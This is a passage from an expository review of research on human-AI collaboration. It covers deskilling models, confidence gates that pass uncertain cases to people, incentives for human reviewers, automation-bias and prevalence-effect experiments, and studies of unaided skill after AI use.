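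Even a worker who foresees all this may choose to let her skill fade. Suppose she produces 1 unit a year without AI, and the AI helps novices and experts equally. For one set of values, Caosun and Aral's formulas imply that her best plan is to use AI for 12.5% of her work. Her output first rises to 1.11, then falls below 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. Adopting the AI is still worthwhile if she discounts the future at 10% a year, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss.

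They use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases in which AI leaves the worker worse off over her whole career than she would have been without it. In the model, a worker who decides for herself how much to use AI can't fall into the trap, because she could always choose not to use it. She can fall into it when a manager with a shorter horizon makes the decision, or when her employer ignores the skill's value to her outside her current job. In one example, a manager who expects to stay for three years sets AI use at 26%, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. The worker ends up with 75% of her potential skill instead of 86%.

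When the AI mostly replaces skill instead of building on it, the model can produce a split between novices and experts. Novices gain most from the AI, so they use it heavily and learn little, which makes them depend on it even more. Experts gain less from it and keep practising. In one example, workers who start with less than about a third of their potential skill eventually lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

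*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends the argument from one worker to successive generations of staff. A manager sees the savings on wages, but not the organization's reduced ability to adapt later, which is missing from the manager's accounts. In every version of the model without an apprenticeship scheme, the savings are more than ten times the measurable cost, with both valued at the manager's discount rate, so a manager who looked only at the figures would have no reason to change course.

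Caosun and Aral assume that using AI always reduces skill. They acknowledge that this leaves out both AI that teaches its users and new skills, such as judging the AI's output. If the new skills are valuable enough, a worker could lose some of her old skill and still be better off.

### Workers who can leave

An employer also has to consider that skilled staff may take their skill elsewhere. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) studies this in a two-period model. It separates progress in AI capability (how good the output is when the AI works) from progress in reliability (how often the AI works). The firm decides how much work to route through a person who is not as good as the AI. Involving her lowers output today but builds skill for later.

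As the AI becomes more reliable, the worker has to be involved in more of the work to keep her skill steady. The share she needs is γ ÷ (φπ + γ), where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is how fast skill fades and φ is how fast people learn. With γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5, values from one of the paper's examples, she must be involved in 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and in 92% if it fails 5% of the time. But a firm with a more reliable AI needs her skill less often, so it has less reason to involve her.

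If workers can't leave, the firm values their skill only for times when the AI fails. It therefore invests most in its least skilled workers, who have the most to learn and whose wages rise least as they improve. A more capable AI does not change this decision, because the workers' skill matters only when the AI is down. But in Gan and Gan's model, a better checker reduces investment in skill, because people and the checker work on the same cases.

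If workers can leave and rival firms pay the same standard wages, a firm can attract them by offering a job that builds skill. Firms may then shift their investment in skill to the most skilled workers still below the AI's level. Involving these workers reduces output only slightly, because they are nearly as good as the AI. They also value extra skill more, under the model's assumption that pay rises faster with skill at higher skill levels. With this competition for workers, a more capable AI increases investment, while a more reliable one can raise or lower it.

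Being able to change jobs does not necessarily protect workers' skill, though. If workers choose jobs mainly for reasons other than training, firms invest less in training than they would if nobody could leave, because a rival may get the benefit. In one example with two identical firms, the first trains its workers, and the second trains nobody and later hires from the same pool. The second firm earns more per worker, 7.73 compared with 7.47.

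### Paying people to check an AI that is nearly always right

Even skilled staff are of little use as checkers if they don't pay attention. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a problem that Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, an employer has to pay more to keep people checking carefully. The employer may go without human checking and accept occasional failures, delay adopting the AI, or even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people alert.

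Suppose checking a case carefully takes effort that a reviewer values at 50 cents, and always reveals any error. Her employer pays a bonus for each correct result but can't see how hard she tries. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, checking raises her chance of the bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $5 to make checking worth her effort. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $50. At 0.1%, it must be at least $500, and the employer would pay it on nearly every case.

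Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that if payment depends only on accuracy, the amount needed to motivate reviewers grows without limit as the AI improves, though cleverer payment rules may slow the growth. Their solution is to plant cases in which the AI's answer is deliberately wrong and pay reviewers a bonus for catching them. If 5% of cases are planted, a $10 bonus is enough to justify 50 cents of effort per case, however accurate the AI is on the other cases. The bonuses cost about 50 cents per case on average. This works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted cases. It also assumes that reviewers care only about money and effort, whereas many doctors would check a scan carefully without a bonus.

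A confidence gate may make it easier to motivate people to check the remaining cases, because they know that the AI is unsure of them. According to Wharton's summary, oversight costs less when people can tell where an AI is likely to fail. In the leaderboard test that Allahyar and colleagues report, with a threshold of 0.9, the AI's best guess was wrong on 39% of the remaining questions and on 2.6% of the questions it decided. By the same arithmetic, a bonus of about $1.30 would be enough to get someone to check the AI's guess on a remaining question, compared with about $19 on a question it had decided.

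### Whether juniors can still pay for their training

An employer that lets its staff's skills decline could hire people trained elsewhere, as long as someone still trains them. The economist Gary Becker pointed out in the 1960s that firms have little reason to pay for training in general skills, because rivals can hire people once they are trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that firms get around this by having juniors do work that brings in revenue while they learn. For example, a law firm may charge clients $400–600 an hour for a first-year lawyer's contract review.

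In *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025), juniors pay for their training by accepting wages below the value of their work, because they can't afford to pay upfront and a promise to pay later isn't credible. If AI does that work, such as contract review, they lose this way of paying. AI raises the floor, the level of knowledge at which a junior becomes more useful than the AI alone. It may also raise the ceiling, the value of a fully trained person who works with AI. Rayo said in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that the outcome depends on which rises faster.

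Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained graduate with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform the AI. If the graduate produces more than e (about 2.72) times as much as the novice, training is guaranteed to be at least as profitable for the employer as it was before AI. If the novice produces work worth $100 a day, for example, the guarantee holds for a graduate who produces $300 but not for one who produces $200. Below the threshold, training might survive, but it gets shorter, and further progress in AI could end it altogether.

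A simplified version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose a junior works for nothing and can leave at any time with whatever she has learned. To keep her, the firm must teach her slowly enough that she never gains by leaving early. If the training lasts T years and the interest rate is r, she must start at e⁻ʳᵀ of a graduate's output. The present value of the firm's income from her is proportional to T × e⁻ʳᵀ, which is highest when T = 1/r. At that length, she starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of a graduate's output. An AI that only does work below that level doesn't affect this arrangement. Once it does more, the firm has to start her at a higher level and has less left to teach her in exchange for her work.

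Possible remedies include loans, government grants, and contracts that let graduates repay the firm by accepting lower wages for some years. Universities could also teach students enough to start above the AI's level, which would shift the cost of early training from employers to students or taxpayers.

This theory also applies only loosely to a gate. Junior radiologists may lose the clear films they would have learned on, but someone still has to read the doubtful ones. If a beginner can't contribute anything useful on those, the minimum skill needed to be useful has risen for her, as it has for the junior lawyer. If she can make a first attempt that a senior corrects, her work can still compensate her employer for some of her training.

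### Practice on the remaining cases

Under a confidence gate, people keep practising every day, but only on the cases the AI is unsure of. None of these models describes how this affects skill. Caosun and Aral do mention an AI that handles routine scans and passes ambiguous ones to a radiologist. They list it among the designs that help preserve skill, because the result depends on her judgement. But their equation for skill accounts only for how much the AI is used, not for which cases it takes.

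In the invented X-ray department, the gate takes 28% of the films. If AI use is measured by the share of films, the equation predicts that the radiologist will end up with 72% of her potential skill. Those films take up only 15% of reading time, so measuring by time raises the prediction to 85%. If the department fills her freed hours with extra films, she practises for as long as before and might lose no skill. The model gives no reason to prefer any of these measures.

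Singh and colleagues warn that a radiology group that sends every routine scan to its AI may find its doctors unprepared for hard cases. But when the AI takes only the cases it is sure of, hard cases are a large part of what the doctors see. The paper also assumes that people who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill. Many radiologists may be better than the AI on the scans it is unsure of, and the model's assumption rules out any decline for them.

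Gan and Gan's sum of human and machine evidence applies to cases that both examine. When an AI gate clears a film, no radiologist reads it, so radiologists' skill with such films matters only if the gate fails or someone audits it. Radiologists use their skill with doubtful films every day, which gives their employer an ordinary business reason to maintain it. The employer has to make a special effort to keep them good at the kind of film the gate clears.

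That effort may be unnecessary if any radiologist who can read a doubtful film can also read a clear one. Gan and Gan suggest treating distinct skills as separate stocks, each with its own rate of loss. The radiologist might have one stock for recognising disease, which she now practises more, and another for knowing how much healthy chests vary, which she practises less. To predict how well she would do if the gate failed, we would need to know how quickly the second stock declines and how much reading doubtful films restores it.

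## Experiments on where to set the gate and how people handle the cases passed to them

To set a threshold with Chow's rule, a designer needs to know the expected loss from passing a case to a person, which depends partly on how likely the person is to get it wrong. Experiments can measure this likelihood and test a common assumption in gate design, that people handle a deferred case just as they would without AI.

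### Comparing the person's accuracy with the AI's

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) reduces the problem to one curve that an organization can measure. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a statement is true, the AI gives a calibrated estimate x of the probability that the answer is yes. The curve, V(x), is the chance that a person who sees this estimate answers correctly.

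An AI that decides alone answers "yes" when x is above 0.5, and is right with probability x. Otherwise it answers "no" and is right with probability 1 − x. Its accuracy is the larger of the two, max(x, 1 − x). To get the most correct answers, the AI should therefore decide a case whenever

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x),

and a person should decide the rest. This is Chow's rule with the cost of passing on a case, c, equal to the person's own error rate, 1 − V(x). It ignores the cost of her time.

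The table applies the rule to three estimates, using values of V(x) from an experiment on fact-checking.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person who sees the estimate decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer. In this framework, a gate improves accuracy only because people make mistakes when they combine the AI's estimate with their own judgement. If training could remove those mistakes, the only reason for a gate would be to save time.

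The method assumes that V(x) depends only on the estimate, not on how the AI words it or which other cases the person receives. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is unlikely to hold exactly, so they used V(x) to predict the results of several arrangements and then tested those arrangements.

### Fact-checking with and without a gate

In the first stage, 1,501 people recruited online each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of them true. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI alone. The best policy was therefore to let the AI judge the statements with those lower or higher estimates and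 pass the rest to people along with its estimate.

In the second stage, a new group made 80,000 judgments, 40 per person, under five arrangements. The table adds full automation for comparison. The times are averages over all statements, counting automated ones as taking zero time.

| Arrangement | Accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, with the AI's estimate on the remaining cases | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
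| Gate, without the estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide every case, with a simplified three-level estimate | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide every case, with the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide every case without AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

All the predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the results. Compared with giving people AI advice on every case, the best gate raised accuracy by 2.6 points and took less than half as much of their time. Nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's estimate on the cases passed to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance.

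Participants' main mistake was overconfidence in their own research. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to weight the AI's estimates correctly would add only 0.1. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when its estimate was 50%, but this seems to have done little harm to the quality of their own evidence.

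The participants were not professional fact-checkers. Answering "true" every time would have been right on about 65% of the statements, and people working without AI did less than four points better than that. With skilled fact-checkers, the gate would probably have to leave more cases to people.

### Whether the AI's easy cases are easy for people

In the fact-checking experiment, the cases the AI was sure of were only slightly easier for people. Participants without AI were right on 64% of the statements in the AI's uncertain middle range, 61% of those it rated likely false and 74% of those it rated likely true. The 74% may partly reflect a habit of answering "true", since 81% of the statements in that group were true. Overall, unaided participants did only 1.6 points better than Agarwal and colleagues would have expected if the AI's confidence were unrelated to how hard people found a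 statement.

This kind of gate mostly reduces the amount of work people have without making their average case much harder, so Autor and Thompson's theory gives little reason to expect higher pay for the workers who remain.

The same cases were harder for both people and AI in a study of wildlife photographs. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used pictures from automatic cameras in the Serengeti, many of which contain no animal. Their gate passed only 1% of the pictures to people, which would cut the human work from about 302 hours a month to 3. They chose 80 of these pictures so that the AI was right on exactly half, and showed them to 198 people recruited online.

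When participants could not see the AI's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the pictures that the AI had classified correctly but only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than a coin toss. How much people's errors overlap with the AI's probably depends a lot on whether people have information that the AI lacks. A distant or well-hidden animal is hard for anyone to see, whereas a fact-checker can look up missing information.

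### The same gate with a better AI

GPT-4o was a leading model when the fact-checking experiment took place in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues later predicted the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026. They kept the original V(x) and replaced GPT-4o's estimates with the new model's on a sample of 5,000 statements. The figures for both models are predictions, so those for GPT-4o differ slightly from the experimental results.

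| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, with the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best gate | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases passed to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy still passes 139 of every 1,000 statements to people, but it produces only about 4 more correct answers than full automation (0.4 points before rounding). Most of those statements have estimates near the edge of the range where people do better than the AI, so passing them on gains little. With GPT-4o, it would pass on 455 and produce about 23 more correct answers. An employer who cared only about accuracy and labour costs might well decide that 4 more correct answers didn't justify paying people to check 139 statements.

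Requiring a person to decide every case also looks worse for accuracy now. Compared with full automation, it would have raised accuracy by 0.8 points with GPT-4o, but it would lower accuracy by 3.4 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, because people would too often overrule a better answer from the model.

The newer model is probably even more accurate than the 86.4% suggests. Agarwal and colleagues examined 20 of the statements it was marked wrong on and found that the database's answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If that share is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than 14%, though 20 statements is a very small sample.

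### How professional radiologists use AI estimates

Professionals may use advice differently from people recruited online. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without an AI's estimates, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

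The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their performance on average. The estimates improved performance when the AI was very confident and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists did perform better when they saw the clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The fact-checking study compares the two groups by estimating how much weight each gave to each source of evidence. A weight of 1 is correct if the two sources are independent. A weight below 1 means people treat the evidence as weaker than it is, and a weight above 1 means they treat it as stronger. The last two columns are calculated from the weights, assuming in each case that the other source favours neither answer.

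| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | An AI estimate of 90% counts as | Own evidence worth 80% counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct use | 1 | 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 64% | 77% |
| Online fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 85% | 90% |

The radiologists judged the strength of their own evidence fairly well but gave the AI far too little weight. The fact-checkers gave the AI nearly enough weight but trusted themselves too much. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may tend to know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. Both groups could lose accuracy by overruling a good AI, but they would need different training.

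In the model that best fits the radiologists' behaviour, they gave the AI's estimate too little weight and also treated it as independent of what they saw. The second error may help explain why the AI's advice sometimes did harm. Too little weight can't explain it alone, because even a small move towards useful evidence is an improvement. For example, a faint shadow might make a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and the AI might give pneumonia a 60% chance because of the same shadow. If she takes the estimate as separate confirmation, she counts the shadow twice and becomes too sure.

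Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) work out the consequences of this mistake mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. When people and the AI use mostly different information, people who make the mistake still benefit from advice. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, so it is better to hide the advice until the AI improves. When the overlap is large, showing them advice is never the best option, and the best arrangement switches directly from people alone to AI alone as the AI improves. At every level of overlap, full automation eventually becomes the best option if the AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it properly.

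In the radiology experiment, the best arrangement likewise gave most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. A gate passes people the cases where the AI's estimate is uncertain, and in those cases seeing the estimate made radiologists perform worse. This is a good reason to hand over such cases without the estimate, and the fact-checking results suggest that little would be lost by leaving it out.

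### What people do when the AI declines to answer

Knowing that the AI has declined to answer can still affect people's decisions when its estimate is hidden. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this effect on 259 hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

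Each clinician handled three patients unaided and then six with AI. For 125 clinicians, the AI showed all its predictions. For the other 134, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message saying it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld. The last row is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | Unaided | With wrong AI advice | When the AI declined |
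|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Sensitivity index (d′) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.43 |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 12 points, which is clear evidence of automation bias. Withholding the advice recovered less than half of that loss. The remaining drop in accuracy, from 62% to 55%, could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant. Greater reluctance to treat does not seem to explain the rise alone, because the clinicians did not also give fewer unneeded treatments.

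Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had to tick a box confirming that it did not mean this. Or they may have concentrated on the conditions for which the AI gave a prediction. The second explanation would not apply to a gate that passes on a whole case, because the person would see no predictions. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may therefore help, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

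The gate in this study was artificial because the researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones. A real gate has only a confidence score, so it would let some confident mistakes through. The unaided patients also always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change.

The finding that radiologists gave AI too little weight is compatible with the finding that these clinicians followed it when it was wrong. A person who gives good advice only a quarter of the weight it deserves will still sometimes follow bad advice. A study that looks only at wrong advice can find harm from following the AI but no benefit. To learn whether people rely on an AI too much overall, researchers also have to count the cases in which people wrongly reject its advice.

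People in the wildlife study were more accurate when they knew that the AI had declined to answer. Bondi and colleagues found that participants were right on 58.4% of the pictures when they saw no message and 61.9% when a message said that the AI had deferred. The researchers suspect that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult picture. Showing the AI's uncertain answer made participants less accurate overall. When it appeared without a deferral message, accuracy rose by 5.1 percentage points on pictures the AI had right and fell by 8.7 points on those it had wrong. Based on those figures, the AI would have to be right about 63% of the time for its answers to improve overall accuracy, but it was right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures.

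These results may not carry over to other work, and Bondi and colleagues doubt that the same pattern would appear with other data or more expert participants. Still, their gate is closer than the clinical one to a system that hands over whole cases, and their results give some support for telling people that the AI was unsure without showing them its guess.

A gate can also change how people treat the advice they receive. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked people to make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes declined. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes declined, apparently because they found it less tiring. Those who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less. The AI declined at random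 and its advice was always sound, so the difference came from how people reacted when it declined, not from better advice.

### When the mix of cases changes

A gate that clears mostly healthy patients leaves a higher proportion of sick ones among those people review. This matters because people miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed targets four times as often when the share of bags containing one was reduced from 50% to 1%.

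The main cause seems to be a change in how much evidence people want before they report something. For example, a reader with a d′ of 2 might catch 84% of abnormal scans and wrongly flag 16% of normal ones. If she becomes more cautious about calling a scan abnormal, she might catch 69% and wrongly flag 7%. She would then miss nearly twice as many abnormal scans, but her d′ would still be 2.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change reliably. Professionals did not differ reliably from beginners. The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they were right, so laboratory studies may overstate the effect for workplaces where feedback comes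 late or never. Small studies also tended to report larger shifts, possibly because studies with weak results went unpublished.

Two studies of breast radiologists come closer to actual work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) inserted 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a US hospital's normal workload over nine months. About 1% of the women whose scans the radiologists read in that period had cancer. Six of the hospital's radiologists later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) took 758 Swedish mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, and compared the original screening decisions with those of radiologists who read the mammograms as one list. The values of d′ are calculated from each study's results.

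| | Cancers caught | Healthy women flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| US study, normal work | 70% | 20% | 1.4 |
| US study, half with cancer | 88% | 27% | 1.8 |
| Swedish study, original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 |
| Swedish study, half with cancer | 81% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Swedish study, half with cancer, with AI advice | 75% | 14% | 1.8 |

In both studies, radiologists caught more cancers when cancer was common. In the Swedish study, they also flagged far more healthy women, but d′ fell too much for a greater willingness to report cancer to be the whole explanation. The study's radiologists lacked the earlier scans and patient information that the original readers could use, which probably made it harder to tell cancer from harmless changes. The US comparison also mixed the effect of prevalence with the difference between a clinic and a laboratory.

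The Swedish results also show how advice can pull people towards an AI's threshold. The AI's threshold had been set in an earlier study so that it flagged healthy women about as often as the average radiologist does in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare. With the AI's advice, the radiologists flagged fewer healthy women, but they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught only 16 they had missed. An AI that advises people on the cases a gate passes to them may need a different threshold from one that reads every case.

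These studies suggest that when a gate clears healthy patients, radiologists will miss fewer of the abnormal scans among the remaining cases but raise more false alarms. Anyone auditing the cleared scans faces the opposite problem. In the invented X-ray department, only 0.7% of the cleared films were abnormal, so an auditor would hardly ever see one and might miss it when she did. She may also look less carefully. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in a German programme spent an average of 39 seconds on scans the AI had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others, though the tagged scans may also have been easier to read. Planting known abnormal scans, as Yin and colleagues propose for motivating reviewers, would make disease less rare for the auditor, but *Reducing the low-prevalence effect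 with probe trials* describes the prevalence effect as hard to reduce.

A very lopsided set of remaining cases can cause a different kind of error. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, applied an ordinary confidence gate to chest X-rays, in which collapsed lungs were rare. At 90% coverage, the gate passed on about 10% of all the X-rays but 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 pictures of galaxies each. Some saw an even mix of two types, and others saw mostly one type. Those who saw mostly one type made more mistakes on the common type, whereas the prevalence effect predicts more mistakes on the rare one.

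Pesenti and colleagues think that participants expected a more even mix of cases and began to doubt their own correct answers, like students who notice that the last five answers on a test were all "B". If that is right, an organization could reduce the problem by telling people what mix the gate sends them. Experienced staff might also learn the mix on their own, but the experiment was too short to test this.

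### How V(x) could change over years of gated work

All the experiments on gates treated V(x), or people's response to the AI, as fixed. The fact-checkers typically finished in 44 minutes, and the clinicians' and wildlife tasks took 20 or 30 minutes. Nobody can lose a professional skill in that time, and most of the online participants did not have one. The prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol also assumes that people respond to its estimates as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's.

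In real work, the gate itself could change V(x). If people are right 65% of the time whatever the AI's estimate, the rule passes them every case with an estimate between 35% and 65%. If their accuracy then falls to 60% for lack of practice, the rule passes them only cases between 40% and 60%, which leaves them with even less practice. Each adjustment improves accuracy at the time, because the rule doesn't account for the practice people get from a case. The reverse could also happen if working on uncertain cases makes people better at them.

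An organization could detect some of this by measuring V(x) every year, if it looked at cases where the AI's estimate is near 50%. When the estimate is near 0% or 100%, a person can score well by copying it, even if she has forgotten how to do the work. An estimate of 50% doesn't favour either answer, so her accuracy there depends mostly on her own skill. But that measures her skill only on the kind of case she still practises. To find out whether she could take over the cases that the AI now decides alone, the organization would have to give her some of them without the AI's estimate.

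## Tests of unaided skill after people have worked with AI

Researchers can measure how working with AI affects people's skill by testing them without it afterward. Trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI give the best evidence about cause and effect, but most are short and involve learners. Studies of experienced professionals cover real work, but they can't easily separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time.

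### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None had used Trio before, though more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The assistant could write a complete, correct solution to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

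The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it, according to Anthropic, the AI company that supported the research. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is why they learned more.

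The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI | Participants | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
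| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and people who ask for explanations might learn more under any conditions.

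This trial is evidence of never-skilling, because nobody had the skill beforehand. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so we don't know from this trial whether the gap would last. Testing unaided skill without supervision also proved hard. In an early pilot, 35% of participants broke the rules by using AI, and about a quarter still did after clearer warnings. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check for AI use.

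### Pupils and lawyers who lost access to AI

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the tool's design in an experiment with high-school mathematics pupils. Some practised with an ordinary ChatGPT interface, some with an AI tutor that gave hints, and some without AI. Yao (2026) reports in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that ordinary ChatGPT raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades on a later exam without AI by 17%, enough to reduce a score of 60 to about 50. The AI tutor also raised practice grades, but did not lower exam grades.

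A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both AI groups were doing well. The same problem could arise at work, where managers mostly see what people produce with AI.

Earlier tools did not always have this effect. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. They suggest that generative AI may be different because it can do the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but they call this a hypothesis with limited support.

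Professionals can learn from AI too. David Autor and colleagues ran a three-month experiment with practising patent lawyers, which Yao also describes. AI improved the lawyers' drafts while they had it. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers showed no average gain, but more of them scored either poorly or well than in the comparison group. AI may have helped some juniors learn and replaced learning for others, which an average would hide.

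Customer-service workers in another study also kept some of the benefit. During outages of their AI assistant, they still handled chats faster than they had before they started using it. Speed is only part of their skill, but deskilling would be expected to make them slower.

### Programmers who practised for years

Researchers can use competitive programming to study people who practise with AI for years and then compete without it. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not check whether people use AI. Yao identified users who had reached the finals of two supervised contests that prohibit AI, one for university teams and one for school pupils.

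Yao could not see who used AI, so the study relies on a pattern that AI use would probably leave in practice records. Users with this pattern solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts per problem and make fewer quick retries after a mistake.

Among users who had not reached the supervised finals, those whose practice looked more like AI use improved less. A difference of one standard deviation in this pattern was associated with a rating gain 18 points smaller, compared with an average gain of about 300. There was no clear link among the finalists. For university finalists who had started competing after mid-2021, Yao estimates that a shift of one standard deviation towards the pattern was associated with their team solving about 0.12 more problems, compared with an average of 4.8, but this link was only borderline significant.

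Yao proposes that the qualifying rounds exclude people who let AI replace their practice and admit those who use it to practise better. This explanation fits the trial results, but the evidence for it is weak. The change in practice did not clearly start with the release of either ChatGPT or the AI coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Newer users differed from older ones mostly on hard problems, whereas AI should have helped most with easy ones. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so some people may have earned their ratings with AI.

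Chess players have had strong computers for much longer. Yao cites a study in which training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. The computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to think about every move. Satellite navigation, by contrast, does the whole task for the driver. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual users' spatial memory declined more steeply over three years. Neither study shows what happens when a machine takes only part of the work.

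### Colonoscopies in Poland before and after AI

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experienced professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas in the bowel. These growths can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

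In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and from then on they switched it on or off at random according to the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with colonoscopies done without AI in the three months after.

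| Colonoscopies without AI | Before (795) | After (648) |
|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the random switching does not rule out other causes for this drop, because every "before" examination preceded every "after" one. Anything else that changed around the end of 2021 could also have lowered the rate.

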